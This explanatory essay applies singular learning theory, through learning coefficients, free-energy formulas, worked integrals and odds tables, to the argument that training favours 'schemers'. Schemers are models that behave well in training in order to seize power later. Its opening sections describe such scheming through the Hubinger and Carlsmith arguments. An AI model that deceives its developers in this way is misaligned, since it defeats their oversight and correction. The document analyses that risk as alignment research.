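# How differences in the learning coefficient translate into posterior odds as the dataset grows

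## What does it mean to turn a simpler goal into prior odds?

In AI safety, a schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later and pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Some researchers expect training to produce schemers because a schemer's goal can be very simple and training tends to favour simple solutions. To turn that tendency into a probability, they need a rule for converting simplicity into odds. The usual rule doubles a solution's odds for every bit by which its description is shorter. Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks, gives another rule, under which the advantage of a simpler solution depends on the amount of training data.

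A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, and the standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In a large network, many settings of the weights reach the same low loss but behave differently on inputs outside the training data. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives an example in which a network learns to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by form both fit the training data perfectly, but in practice the network sorts by colour. Inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one such rule over another. A schemer and a model with the intended goal behave alike in training, so Hubinger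 treats the choice between them as a matter of inductive bias too.

### Why a schemer can have a simple goal

Suppose a model wants as many gold coins as possible in the long run and understands that it is in training. If it goes after coins openly, training will change its goal. It will get more coins by behaving as its developers wish until it has the power to collect them freely. The same reasoning would apply to a model that wanted stamps or paperclips. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, then a very wide variety of goals would motivate a model to do it, though he has doubts about whether the condition holds. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent when developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level and understands its own situation.

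A schemer's goal only has to reach far enough into the future to make power worth having. Other models that do well in training need more specific goals. What Carlsmith calls a training saint pursues the goal that the training process specifies, and a reward-on-the-episode seeker pursues the reward itself, within the period that training scores. Because so many goals would suit a schemer, training may find one that is simpler than any goal a training saint could have.

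Hubinger makes the comparison quantitative by dividing a model into parts and adding up their complexities:

complexity of the model = complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the goal

Hubinger assumes training so demanding that every successful model needs essentially the same world model (its knowledge of how things work) and the same optimisation procedure (whatever finds actions that serve a goal). Those terms then cancel when we compare models, and only the goals differ. Specifying a model that has adopted the training objective as its own goal requires specifying the whole objective, while a schemer requires only the simplest possible long-term goal. The schemer's advantage grows as developers ask for more complicated behaviour.

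Hubinger offers the sum as a convenient picture and doubts that real models will look quite like it. One worry is that a schemer has extra work to do, since it must figure out what its developers want and decide to do it. He replies that this work happens in the activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input, so it takes computing time but adds nothing to the weights. Carlsmith is less sure, and thinks the extra reasoning could take up parameters of its own. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the picture altogether. They argue that training is unlikely to build a separate slot for a goal, because keeping a general-purpose engine that could serve any goal is inefficient. If they are right, the first two terms of the sum need not cancel, and comparing goals alone leaves out part of the difference between the models.

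### Odds, bits and nats

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any data, by the likelihood, the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior. Two hypotheses are easier to compare using odds, the ratio of one probability to the other.

If a coin is either fair or two-headed, and is initially eight times as likely to be fair, the prior odds that it is fair are 8 to 1. The probability of heads is one half for a fair coin and one for a two-headed coin, so each head halves these odds. After five heads in a row, the posterior odds are 8 to 32, or 1 to 4.

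Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The prior log-odds are 3 bits in favor of the fair coin, five heads subtract 5 bits, and the posterior log-odds are −2 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the same posterior log-odds are about −1.39 nats. Loss in machine learning is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. On a run of heads, the fair coin has a loss of 0.693 nats per toss and the two-headed coin has a loss of zero. The difference, here 0.693 nats per toss, is the loss gap.

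A schemer and a training saint that do equally well in training have the same loss, so their likelihoods are equal and the data don't change the odds between them. The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, which is why a small preference for simplicity can matter so much in the argument.

### The rule of a factor of two per bit

The usual prior comes from theoretical computer science. As the online explainer *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes it, this prior assigns each program a weight proportional to 2^(-K), where K is the length of the program's description in bits. A program that is b bits shorter than another therefore gets 2^b times the weight. If we replace K with Hubinger's sum and cancel the shared terms, a goal that is b bits shorter is favoured 2^b to 1, so ten bits give odds of 1,024 to 1. Hubinger asks how many "bits underwater" developers are, meaning how strongly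 training leans towards a deceptive model by default. He thinks ten bits would be manageable, perhaps with a technique as ordinary as combining several models. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to rebuild the training process from scratch. He does not claim to know which figure is closer to the truth.

These odds compare two individual goals, but the argument is about schemers as a class. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger shows how the rule handles a whole class. Suppose it takes s bits to specify that a goal is long-term and t more to specify which long-term goal it is. Each complete goal then has weight 2^(-(s+t)). If every string of t bits picks out a usable goal, there are 2^t such goals, and their weights add up to 2^(-s), which doesn't depend on t. Against an intended goal of a bits, schemers as a class have odds of 2^(a−s), which can favor them even when every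 individual schemer's goal is longer than the intended one. Under this rule, doubling the number of usable goals raises the odds as much as making each goal one bit shorter, which helps explain why writers on scheming switch so easily between counting goals and measuring their length.

None of this is meaningful until we specify which length we mean. Carlsmith separates several meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program a person would need to write out the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This notion underlies Hubinger's talk and the weight 2^(-K), and it depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity is the number of the network's parameters that the algorithm occupies. Carlsmith prefers this notion because parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to work with, though he leaves open how to measure it.

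Trivial simplicity is another name for high prior probability. In Carlsmith's example of a murder in a town of a thousand people, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more of the suspects fit it. Saying that simple goals are probable then only repeats the definition. Belrose and Pope make the same objection to the argument for schemers. They argue that if a short description just means a description in a code that gives short names to likely things, we can't use intuitions about which goals are simple to learn which are likely. The objection is fair, so a useful rule for converting simplicity into prior odds needs a kind of simplicity that we could measure without already knowing the odds.

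### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. Both are in parameters and assume a network with a trillion parameters.

He first estimates how many parameters a network needs to represent a concept such as honesty from scratch. He assumes that at most 1 per cent of the network, or ten billion parameters, goes to concepts of that complexity, and that the network represents at least 10,000 of them. That leaves at most about a million parameters for each. If the simplest schemer's goal took a single parameter, the schemer would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

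Carlsmith thinks this favors the argument far too much. A schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to imitate it, so both models already use parameters to represent the concept. A simpler goal can therefore save only parameters used to point to the concept and make it the goal. Suppose that the world model holds 2^50 concepts, roughly a million billion. Strings of 50 bits are enough to give each concept a different label, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has a pointer of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and does not work them out, but he concludes that the differences are probably very small. He finds the simplicity argument quite a bit less persuasive than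 the counting argument.

Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on how simplicity is supposed to help. In the mechanism that Carlsmith finds most convincing, a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses and so improves performance. The saving should then be measured as a share of the network, and one part in twenty billion will hardly improve anything. Under the rule of a factor of two per bit, the odds depend on the absolute difference, because the parameters that both models have in common cancel. At one bit per parameter, a difference of 50 parameters gives odds of 2^50, or about 1.1 million billion to 1. The earlier figure of 999,999 parameters would give odds with some 301,000 digits. Carlsmith does not make this calculation, but it follows directly from the rule. A reader could therefore accept his estimate of 50, agree that it is tiny, and still be almost certain that training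 favours the schemer.

There are two reasons to distrust such a large number. First, fifty bits is an upper bound on an average, and Carlsmith notes that the intended goal may have a much shorter pointer than average because it comes up constantly in training. Second, the rule leads to a strange prediction about schemers. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even when every training task was about gold coins. At two to one per bit, a schemer with a goal about gold coins that was 20 bits longer would be about a million times less likely. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this, and most accounts of how schemers might arise give them goals with some connection to their training.

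### From a prior over goals to a posterior over weights

SGD does not carry out Bayesian inference. It follows one path through weight space, and where it ends may depend on where it began. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that true Bayesian inference is computationally out of reach in practice, and that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer the same solutions. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late-stage SGD as diffusion through a porous material and find that, with reasonable training settings, it settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for how accessible each region is. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) says that SGD need not find the most probable weights, but that singular learning theory has been a useful guide to how networks develop their internal structure. The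 Bayesian odds are best read as describing which solutions the loss and the prior favour, without accounting for the path of training.

Within that idealisation the hypotheses are settings of the weights, and a goal matters only through the weights that implement it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives the posterior in the form

p_n(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w)

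Here w is a setting of the weights, φ(w) is the prior density at w, n is the number of training examples, and L_n(w) is the average loss on them. The factor β scales the influence of the data and equals 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. Because weights vary continuously, any single setting has zero probability, so we compare regions by their posterior mass, the share of the total posterior probability that falls in each. We therefore use "solution" to mean a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the expected loss, together with its neighbourhood.

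Two programs that predict the data equally well keep the same odds as n grows, but the odds between two solutions with the same minimum loss can still change. This is because more data also lowers the probability of the slightly worse settings near each solution, and one solution may have more of these than the other. The relevant simplicity is then that of the whole arrangement of weights. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that discussions of scheming have usually meant the simplicity of the goal in isolation.

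Under the 2^b rule, each bit of simplicity doubles the odds, whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a trillion. In singular learning theory, the posterior mass near a solution shrinks as n^(-λ), where n is the number of examples and the learning coefficient λ plays the part of complexity. Lowering λ by one therefore multiplies the odds by a factor that grows with n.

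## Why does the posterior mass around a solution shrink as n^(-λ)?

As a dataset grows, fewer settings of the weights remain compatible with it. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the compatible region shrinks around a given solution. Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but a model allows its probability of heads to be 1/2 + w, where w is an unknown weight. Ten thousand tosses aren't enough to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time, though they easily rule out 55 per cent. Ruling out 50.5 per cent just as firmly takes a million tosses. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise, so the range of compatible weights shrinks as n^(-1/2), and λ is 1/2.

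### Which weights survive n examples

Let w* be the best weights in some region, and let the excess loss K(w) be the average loss per example at w minus the average loss at w*. For the coin, K(w) is about 2w². Over n examples the difference adds up to about nK(w) nats, so Bayesian inference multiplies the probability density at w, relative to the density at w*, by about exp(-nK(w)). An excess loss of 0.1/n leaves 90 per cent of the relative density, 1/n leaves 37 per cent, and 10/n leaves less than one part in 20,000. The remaining mass is therefore roughly the prior probability of the weights with an excess loss below 1/n.

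Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proves a cruder but rigorous bound. For any fixed r below 1/2, the weights with an excess loss above n^(-r) together contribute less than exp(-√n) once n is large, even if we weaken the influence of the data by a factor of order log n. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, derive the 1/n scale from data compression. When a sender uses a model to compress n examples, the best tolerance for specifying that model is proportional to 1/n. A smaller tolerance takes extra bits, and n examples are too few to make up for them.

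The n^(-λ) rate describes the mass around a solution before the posterior is rescaled to total 1. If a network had only one solution, that solution would keep all the rescaled mass however much data arrived. With several solutions, rescaling divides each one's mass by the same number, so the odds between them don't change.

### Five small examples

To find λ, we choose a tolerance ε, measure the volume of weights with excess loss below ε, and find the power of ε with which that volume scales. Suppose each weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

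Suppose there is one weight, w. If the excess loss is w², the weights with excess loss below a tolerance ε satisfy |w| < √ε. They fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01 and the second from −0.1 to 0.1. The second is wider because w⁴ is flatter than w² near zero.

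Suppose there are two weights, a and b, and the excess loss is a² + b². The points where it is below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is only a², the points fill a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. The strip's area is 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. In this second case, a is pinned, meaning that it has to be ever more precise as n grows, while b is free, because it can vary without changing the loss. An ordinary pinned weight adds 1/2 to λ and a free weight adds nothing.

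The last example is an excess loss of a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best weights form a cross, and the survivors satisfy |ab| < √ε. Writing s for √ε, the area in one quarter of the square is

s + ∫ (s/a) da = s + s log(1/s), with the integral running from a = s to a = 1.

The four quarters have a total area of 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The power of ε is still 1/2, but there is now also a logarithm, which comes from the arms of the cross, where one weight is so small that the other can vary widely. Values of a between 0.1 and 1 contribute as much area as values between 0.01 and 0.1, and a smaller tolerance adds more of these ranges. The multiplicity m accounts for such logarithms. It is 2 for a²b² and 1 for the other four examples.

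Setting ε to 1/n gives the share of the prior that survives n examples:

| Excess loss | λ | m | Share left at n = 10,000 | Share left at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| a², with b free | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

These figures treat 1/n as a sharp cut-off, whereas the true factor exp(-nK(w)) falls off smoothly. For w² we can check the difference by doing the integral. Substituting u = √n·w gives

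∫ exp(-nw²) dw = n^(-1/2) ∫ exp(-u²) du = √π · n^(-1/2) ≈ 1.77 n^(-1/2)

The integral runs over the whole line, but for large n almost all of it comes from weights near zero. The cut-off gave 2n^(-1/2), which has the right exponent but a constant about 13 per cent too large. Lin, in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, makes the same kind of substitution for any power of w, and the result for w⁴ is proportional to n^(-1/4). For a product of two weights, Lin's integral has an extra factor of log n, consistent with the area of the cross.

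### The general volume law

The same pattern holds far beyond these examples. If the excess loss is an analytic function, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, then as ε approaches zero

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (-log ε)^(m-1)

V(ε) is the prior volume of weights with an excess loss below ε. Setting ε to 1/n gives c n^(-λ) (log n)^(m-1), where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer.

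This is hard to prove because the best weights of a real model can form a complicated set that crosses itself or comes to sharp points. Near such places, the loss need not look like any of the five examples. Resolution of singularities, a theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964, provides new coordinates in which it does. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) explains how the proof uses them. The new coordinates u₁, …, u_d cover the region in a finite number of patches. In each patch, the excess loss is a product of even powers of the coordinates, with u_j raised to the power 2k_j. Changing coordinates also stretches or squeezes volumes, by a factor that is a positive function times a product of powers of the coordinates, with u_j raised to the power h_j.

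Once everything is a product of powers, a single coordinate with powers 2k and h gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The smallest of these exponents, over all coordinates and patches, is λ, because the volume with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly and outweighs the rest as ε approaches zero. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share this exponent.

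We can test the recipe on the disc. Setting a = u and b = uv turns a² + b² into u²(1 + v²), and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by |u|. The coordinate u therefore has 2k = 2 and h = 1, so its exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the power of ε in the disc's area, πε. A second patch with a and b exchanged covers the rest of the disc.

Watanabe's 2012 paper applies the method to a small neural network with three weights and an excess loss of (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one patch, substituting c = ab(bv − 1) turns the loss into a²b⁴(1 + v²) and multiplies volumes by |ab²|. This gives an exponent of 1 for a and 3/4 for b. No other patch gives an exponent below 3/4, so λ = 3/4. If the loss grew quadratically in every direction away from the solution, λ would be 3/2.

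Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes the explicit calculation as notoriously difficult and generally impractical. Mathematicians have worked out λ for some families of networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists several, including deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones.

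### Watanabe's free-energy formula

The volume law is about the expected loss, but the posterior depends on the loss on n particular examples, which varies by chance. Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed that this variation does not change the exponent. If K_n(w) is the excess loss on the sample, then

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξ_n(w)

where ξ_n(w) is a random fluctuation whose typical size does not grow with n. Among the surviving weights, nK(w) is around 1 or less, so chance changes their mass by a factor that has no trend as n grows. Where nK(w) is large, it is much larger than its own square root, and a lucky sample can't rescue the weights there.

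Combining this with the volume law gives the free-energy formula:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the mass before rescaling, which is the integral of exp(-nL_n(w)) φ(w) over the weights, where φ(w) is the prior density. A lower free energy therefore means more mass. L_n(w₀) is the average training loss at w₀, a setting of the weights with the lowest expected loss, so nL_n(w₀) is the total loss on the dataset. The next two terms come from the volume law with ε = 1/n, and all logarithms are natural. The O(1) term covers everything that does not grow with n, including the effects of the prior density, the curvature of the loss, the size of flat regions and random variation in the sample.

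Taking the exponential of −F_n turns the formula back into a mass, which is the product of exp(-nL_n(w₀)), n^(-λ), (log n)^(m-1), and a factor that does not grow or shrink steadily with n. When we compare solutions with the same training loss, the first factor cancels and most of the difference in mass comes from n^(-λ). At a million examples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6. At a trillion, they are 27.6 and 3.3, so the multiplicity m matters much less than λ unless two solutions have nearly the same λ.

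Statisticians knew a special case of the formula long before singular learning theory. A model is regular if its weights determine its predictions uniquely and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. Near that setting, the excess loss is approximately a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates, where d is the number of weights. The survivors fill an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the free energy is approximately

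nL_n + (d/2) log n

This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978 for choosing between models. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an online explainer, uses it to choose a polynomial for data from a noisy quadratic curve. The quadratic has the lowest BIC, at 62.80, compared with 63.09 for a straight line and 64.83 for a cubic. The cubic fits slightly better than the quadratic, with a loss of 0.9280 against 0.9283, but its additional parameter gives it a higher BIC.

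In a regular model, the penalty depends only on the number of weights. Neural networks are singular, and their λ can be much smaller than d/2. It can also change with the data, as in a network with one hidden neuron and output a·tanh(bx). If the correct output is always zero, the network can fit the data with either a = 0 or b = 0. The excess loss near the origin behaves like a²b², so the volume law gives λ = 1/2. If the correct output is tanh(x), the weights must both be 1 or both be −1. Neither weight can vary freely, so λ = 1.

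*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives a formula for λ in somewhat larger networks, which have one hidden layer and square the input to each hidden neuron. A neuron with 20 inputs and 10 outputs has 30 weights, but it generally adds 29/2 to λ instead of 30/2. Doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged, so the weights can move in one direction without affecting the output. Using fewer neurons lowers λ much more. A solution that effectively uses ten such neurons has λ = 145, and one that uses five has λ = 72.5. The formula assumes that the neurons in use have no special algebraic relations with one another, and the paper presents it as a reference point that does not cover every solution.

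### Several solutions in one network

Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole weight space, but comparing two solutions in one network requires a coefficient for each. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines one for a local minimum w* of the expected loss, using a ball around w* small enough to contain no weights with a lower loss. The definition uses the volume of weights in that ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε approaches zero, this volume follows the same law as before, where the exponent λ(w*) is now the local learning coefficient and m(w*) is the local multiplicity.

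Solutions that lie close together and fit equally well can have different coefficients. If the excess loss is a²b⁴, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly. Around a point where a = 0 and b is not zero, the excess loss rises as a², so λ = 1/2. Around any point where b = 0, λ = 1/4. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* interprets λ as half the codimension of the set of best weights. In simple cases, the codimension is the number of independent directions that lead off the set, which is the number of pinned weights. In degenerate cases such as w⁴, it can be a fraction.

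The mass in the ball around w* has its own free energy:

F_n(w*) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O(1)

This holds only if w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good setting inside the ball. w* does not have to be the best solution in the whole network, so we can also apply the formula to solutions with different losses. If two solutions have the same loss, their free energies differ mainly by the difference in λ times log n.

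Lau and colleagues also prove that λ(w*) stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. Such a change multiplies volumes near w* by factors between two fixed positive numbers, so it can alter the constant c but not the exponent. Unlike the length of a program, λ therefore does not depend on the choice of notation, though it does depend on the network's architecture and the distribution of the data. Because λ is defined only in terms of losses and volumes, we could in principle measure this kind of simplicity without already knowing the odds.

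### What the formula assumes

The derivation requires n independent examples from a single distribution. If examples repeat or depend on one another, n is no longer the number of separate pieces of evidence.

The loss must be analytic, because Hironaka's theorem does not cover all smooth functions. For example, an excess loss of exp(-1/w²) is smooth but so flat at zero that the interval where it stays below ε has length 2/√(log(1/ε)). This length shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. Networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that replaces negative inputs with zero, are not analytic either. In *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) says that the practical solution is to treat them as close enough to analytic, which seems to work well in experiments. The experiments offer some support for this approximation but do not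 prove that it is valid.

The weight space must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Lin shows that if two positive weights can be arbitrarily large, the area where their product is below a given tolerance is infinite. The local version avoids this because a closed ball is compact. The prior must also be positive at the solution. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singular points, and Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2 in singular models, which removes the advantage they get from a smaller λ.

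The least familiar condition is relatively finite variance. It concerns the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that w and the best weights give to each example. The average square of this logarithm must be no more than a constant times the excess loss of w. Weights that are nearly as good as the best ones must therefore make nearly the same predictions, which keeps the fluctuation ξ_n under control. The condition always holds if the model is regular or if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy may then follow a different formula. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

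A related problem can affect comparisons between solutions. If two solutions have the same expected loss but make different predictions on the training distribution, their total losses on the sample will usually differ by chance by an amount of order √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This doesn't happen if a schemer and a training saint give identical outputs throughout training, but equal average performance is not enough to prevent it.

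Finally, n must be large, and the formula does not specify how large. Suppose the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates very close to zero, so λ = 1/2. But the two terms are equal at w = 0.01, where each is 10^(-8). With far fewer than 100 million examples, most surviving weights lie further out, where w⁴ dominates, and the mass shrinks roughly as n^(-1/4). Pepin Lehalleur similarly notes that when a regular model is close to a singular one, the regular formula becomes meaningful only at very large n, while the singular model's formula is useful at much smaller n. He adds that Watanabe's proofs contain bounds for every n, although he knew of no one who had applied them.

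## How much is a difference in λ worth, and how small a loss gap cancels it?

The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of its mass, so subtracting one free energy from another gives the log-odds between two solutions. Suppose two solutions in the same network have the same training loss and the same multiplicity. Let Δλ be the more complex solution's λ minus the simpler one's. The loss terms cancel, which leaves

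log-odds for the simpler solution = Δλ log n + log C

odds for the simpler solution = C · n^(Δλ)

The constant C covers everything that does not grow with n, such as the prior density and the size of flat regions. In bits, the simpler solution's advantage is Δλ log₂ n + log₂ C. The table sets C = 1, and its entries are new calculations, not published results.

| n | Bits per unit of λ | Odds from one extra pinned weight (Δλ = 1/2) |
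|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10 | 32 to 1 |
| 10⁶ | 20 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10⁹ | 30 | 32,000 to 1 |
| 10¹³ | 43 | 3.2 million to 1 |

Doubling n multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler solution by 2^(Δλ), which adds Δλ bits to the log odds. This fits how Lau and colleagues interpret λ, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when we halve an already small tolerance. The tolerance that matters after n examples is about 1/n, so doubling n halves it. This raises the number of bits needed to specify the more complex solution by Δλ more than it does for the simpler one.

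The odds change despite the tie because the weights around the two solutions do not predict equally well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, shows that if a model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, a Bayesian who averages predictions over the posterior after n examples expects to lose about λ/n nats more on the next example than the best weights would. If one solution has λ = 30 and another has λ = 5, the expected extra losses at n = 1,000 are 0.03 and 0.005 nats, so the next example multiplies the odds for the λ = 5 solution by about 1.025. At n = 1,000,000, the effect of one example on the log odds is a thousand times smaller. Adding up Δλ/k for every k from 1 to n gives a total change in the log odds of roughly Δλ log n.

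### An exact case

We can check the formula on two solutions simple enough to integrate. Near the simpler one, the excess loss is a², and b can take any value in an interval of length 1. Near the more complex one, the excess loss is a² + b². The prior density is the same at both. For large n, the masses before rescaling are proportional to

simpler: ∫∫ exp(-na²) da db = √(π/n)

more complex: ∫∫ exp(-n(a² + b²)) da db = π/n

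The ratio is √(n/π), which is about 18 at n = 10³ and 564 at n = 10⁶. The simpler solution has λ = 1/2 and the other has λ = 1, so the exponent of n is their difference, 1/2. The constant is C = 1/√π, or about 0.56.

The second integral is a special case of a formula Levine gives for regular models with d weights. In that formula, the mass is proportional to (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of a determinant, which measures the curvature of the loss in all directions together. Here d = 2 and the determinant is 4, which again gives π/n.

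### When the constant cancels the advantage

With Δλ = 1/2 and a million examples, n^(Δλ) is 1,000, so a constant factor of 1/1,000 cancels the advantage. Such constants are easy to produce. If b can move freely only over an interval of length 0.001, the ratio in the example falls from 564 to 0.56, making the more complex solution slightly more probable. The two solutions become equally probable when n reaches about 3.1 million.

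Weak curvature can have the same effect. Suppose b is free over a unit interval again, but the more complex solution's excess loss is a² + 0.000001b². Its λ is still 1, but moving b by 1/2 raises the loss by only 0.00000025 nats per example, or a quarter of a nat over a million examples. With that much data, b is still barely constrained, so the two solutions have nearly equal mass.

Constants can matter even when Δλ is large, because C can grow or shrink with the number of weights involved. If 50 weights are free in one solution and pinned in the other, Δλ = 25, and n^(Δλ) contributes 498 bits at a million examples. If each weight behaves like b in the exact case, C is 0.56^50, which subtracts 41 bits and leaves 457. If each weight can move freely only over an interval of length 0.001, C subtracts another 498 bits and the advantage is gone. By contrast, a fixed constant of 1/1,000 for the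 whole solution would subtract only 10 bits.

When C is below 1 and the losses are equal, the more complex solution leads at first, and the simpler one overtakes it at n = C^(-1/Δλ). This loosely resembles grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a solution that generalises. But as Cullen and colleagues point out, grokking happens during training on a fixed dataset, so n stays the same while the network changes. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the theory can describe a switch to a simpler solution of equal loss only through the lower-order terms of the free energy.

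### The log log n term

If the two solutions have different multiplicities, the odds are also multiplied by (log n)^(Δm), where Δm is the simpler solution's multiplicity minus the other's. Each unit of Δm adds 3.8 bits to the log odds at a million examples and 4.9 bits at 10¹³, much less than a unit of λ does.

When two solutions have the same λ, the posterior still increasingly favors the one with higher multiplicity, but slowly. In the earlier examples, the ratio of the surviving volume for a²b² to that for a² with b free is 1 + ½ log n, which reaches only 16 at n = 10¹³.

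In a large network Δm may be large, since the multiplicity can in principle be as high as the number of weights. A difference of 10 would be worth 38 bits at a million examples, almost as much as two units of λ. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies singular learning theory to computer programs, says some lower-order terms are likely to matter in its setting and treats λ as a starting point for the theory.

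### When the simpler solution fits slightly worse

Now suppose the simpler solution has a higher loss, by δ nats per example. Over n examples the gap costs it nδ nats, so

log-odds for the simpler solution = Δλ log n − nδ + log C

If C = 1, the simpler solution leads as long as

n / log n < Δλ / δ

Carroll and colleagues and *You Are What You Eat* both derive this condition, assuming that the lower-order terms cancel. Solving it for δ gives the break-even loss gap:

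δ = Δλ log n / n

At a million examples, a loss gap of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats per example cancels a difference of 1 in λ, and a gap of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats cancels a difference of 25. At 10¹³ examples, the gap that cancels a difference of 25 is 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. The simpler solution then loses its advantage if the probabilities it gives to the correct outcomes are lower by even one part in ten billion on average.

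With Δλ = 25, the simpler solution remains more probable if its total loss is less than 345 nats above its rival's over a million examples, or less than 748 nats above it over 10¹³. This limit only about doubles, although the second dataset is ten million times larger. If the two solutions differ only on certain rare inputs, where the simpler one does worse by one nat each time, it remains more probable with fewer than 345 such inputs in the first dataset, or fewer than 748 in the second.

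*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) calculates a crossover for a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and in many of the network's solutions these vectors form a regular polygon. The pentagon represents five of the inputs, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. The hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.04819. It fixes three more parameters (the two coordinates of the sixth vector and a bias), so its λ is 8.5.

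With Δλ = 1.5 and a loss gap of 0.02055, the condition without constants predicts a crossover from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also include the prior, which favours small weights. The hexagon has larger weights, so its prior density is lower by a factor of about 16, which moves the predicted crossover to 601. For another pair of solutions, they find that including the prior moves the predicted crossover from 327 to 380. Constants can therefore shift a crossover noticeably even when the loss gap and Δλ mostly determine where it falls.

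### Why more data can favour either solution

An exact tie in loss and a very small loss gap give similar log-odds when n is small, but opposite results as n grows. The next table, also calculated from the formula, shows the simpler solution's log-odds for Δλ = 25 and C = 1, first with equal losses and then with a gap of one millionth of a nat per example.

| n | Exact tie | Gap of 10⁻⁶ nats | Break-even gap |
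|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 249 bits | 249 bits | 0.17 nats |
| 10⁶ | 498 bits | 497 bits | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats |
| 10⁹ | 747 bits | −695 bits | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats |
| 10¹³ | 1,080 bits | −14 million bits | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats |

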